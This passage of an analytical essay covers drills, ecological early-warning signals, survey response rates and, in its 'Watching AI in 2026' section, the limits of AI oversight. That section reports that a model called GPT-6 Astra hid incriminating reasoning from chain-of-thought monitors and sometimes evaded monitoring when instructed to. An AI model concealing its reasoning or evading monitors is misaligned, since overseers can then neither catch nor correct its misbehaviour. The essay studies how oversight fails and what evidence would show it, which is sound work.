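Managers can improve a drill's results by announcing it in advance, choosing a quiet week or bringing back retired experts. A surprise drill is a better test, but it may put patients at risk, so a hospital might begin with simulated cases or run the AI in the background as a safeguard. Staff should also sometimes practice replacing the measure that the AI pursues, since an organization could run well by hand while still pursuing the wrong measure.

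### Slower recovery as a warning

Ecologists have looked for a warning that would work in many systems. A system near a threshold often recovers more slowly from small shocks, which they call critical slowing down. The lake model from earlier, whose clear state disappears at an inflow of about 0.66, shows the effect.

| Inflow | Nutrient level | Time for a small shock to fade by half | Correlation between successive readings |
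|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| 0.650 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| 0.659 | 0.75 | 5.9 | 0.89 |

Between the last two rows, the nutrient level rises by only about 5 percent, but a shock takes three times as long to fade. Because each shock lasts longer, successive readings are also more alike. Researchers can look for this rising correlation, or for wider swings, without disturbing the lake.

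The method has worked under good conditions. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a small Michigan lake and saw warning signs more than a year before its food web finished changing. But they knew which change they were causing and had a similar, undisturbed lake nearby for comparison.

Its wider record as a warning sign is poor. In 2023, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested such warnings on plankton data from lakes around the world, and most did no better than chance. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found no consistent slowing before major stock market crashes, although prices did become more variable. A sudden shock can also push a system over a threshold before any slowing appears. Researchers who study only systems that collapsed are prone to false alarms. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed with simulations that such systems can appear to give warnings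 even when they collapsed by chance.

The method works poorly on social data. To tell a correlation of 0.71 from one of 0.89 with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need about 85 readings from each of two periods. For a yearly statistic, that means about 170 years without a change in the definition, the law or the data collection method. Monthly surveys provide more readings, but three quarters of the households in the Current Population Survey are normally the same from one month to the next, so successive readings are similar for reasons unrelated to any threshold.

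The survey's response rate is an example of a misleading recovery. It fell by almost 5 points around the 2025 shutdown, and by February 2026 it was statistically back on its earlier trend. Miller and Pitts found that households that had joined before the shutdown were responding unusually well, while those that joined afterward were below trend in 12 of 13 readings. The earlier group will all have left the sample by January 2027. The trend itself was falling by more than 2 points a year, so the response rate would still have been declining even after a full return to trend.

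Drills avoid some of these problems because an organization can repeat roughly the same shock every year and time the recovery. If recovery kept taking longer, that would be worrying even if no threshold were near.

### Watching AI in 2026

AI developers watch for misbehavior partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that this monitoring was less dependable for Astra than for the company's previous model. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

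Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide things, so it doesn't show that Astra does this in ordinary use. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehavior about half as often as with the previous model.

But flags can halve either because behavior improved or because the monitor missed more misbehavior. If each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases from the old one and 40 from the new one, the count would halve with no improvement in behavior. Astra respected its limits better in other OpenAI tests, so missed cases are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, as models get better at hiding misbehavior, a falling count of flags becomes weaker evidence of good behavior. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond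 reading their reasoning.

Outside measurement has reached a different limit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Just over three months earlier, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had more than doubled the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours, but only to 31 out of 228.

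Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people may also inflate the results for the best models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for this might lower those results by about 30 percent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. A reading of 16 hours could therefore mean about 11 hours, or as few as 6.

METR tests what models can do, and they have reached the top of the range its tasks can measure. This isn't evidence of proxy drift, but it would become a sign of failing correction if evaluators regularly took longer to build new tasks than developers took to build models that outgrew them. OpenAI and METR both disclosed these limits themselves, which supports the optimists' view, but disclosure helps only if someone then builds a better check.

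### Readings that would count against each view

It would count against the optimists if several unrelated fields took longer to reverse documented harms even though the evidence was as good as before, or if people trained with AI kept missing planted faults after months of unaided practice. So would drills that took longer every year, especially in organizations that were trying to improve. A large scandal wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect failures and an optimist would point to the repair that followed.

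If these readings stayed about the same or improved over a decade of heavy AI use, that would be evidence against the pessimists' view. Shorter records would prove little, as in the small model. Newcomers' results would be more informative than the profession's average, because its older members trained without AI.

The American survey data don't yet support either side. Response rates have fallen and agencies have lost experienced people, but researchers have found little bias so far, and BLS still finds and publishes its own errors. AI has little to do with the decline, since household response was already falling in 2013. An independent measure can still weaken for ordinary reasons at a time when people may need it more.

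Pessimists in particular should say in advance which good results they would accept as evidence against their view. In Christiano's story, economic statistics and satisfaction scores look fine even when things have gone wrong, so good figures of that kind can't refute it. Good results on planted faults and surprise drills can refute it, provided that neither the institution nor its AI chooses the test.
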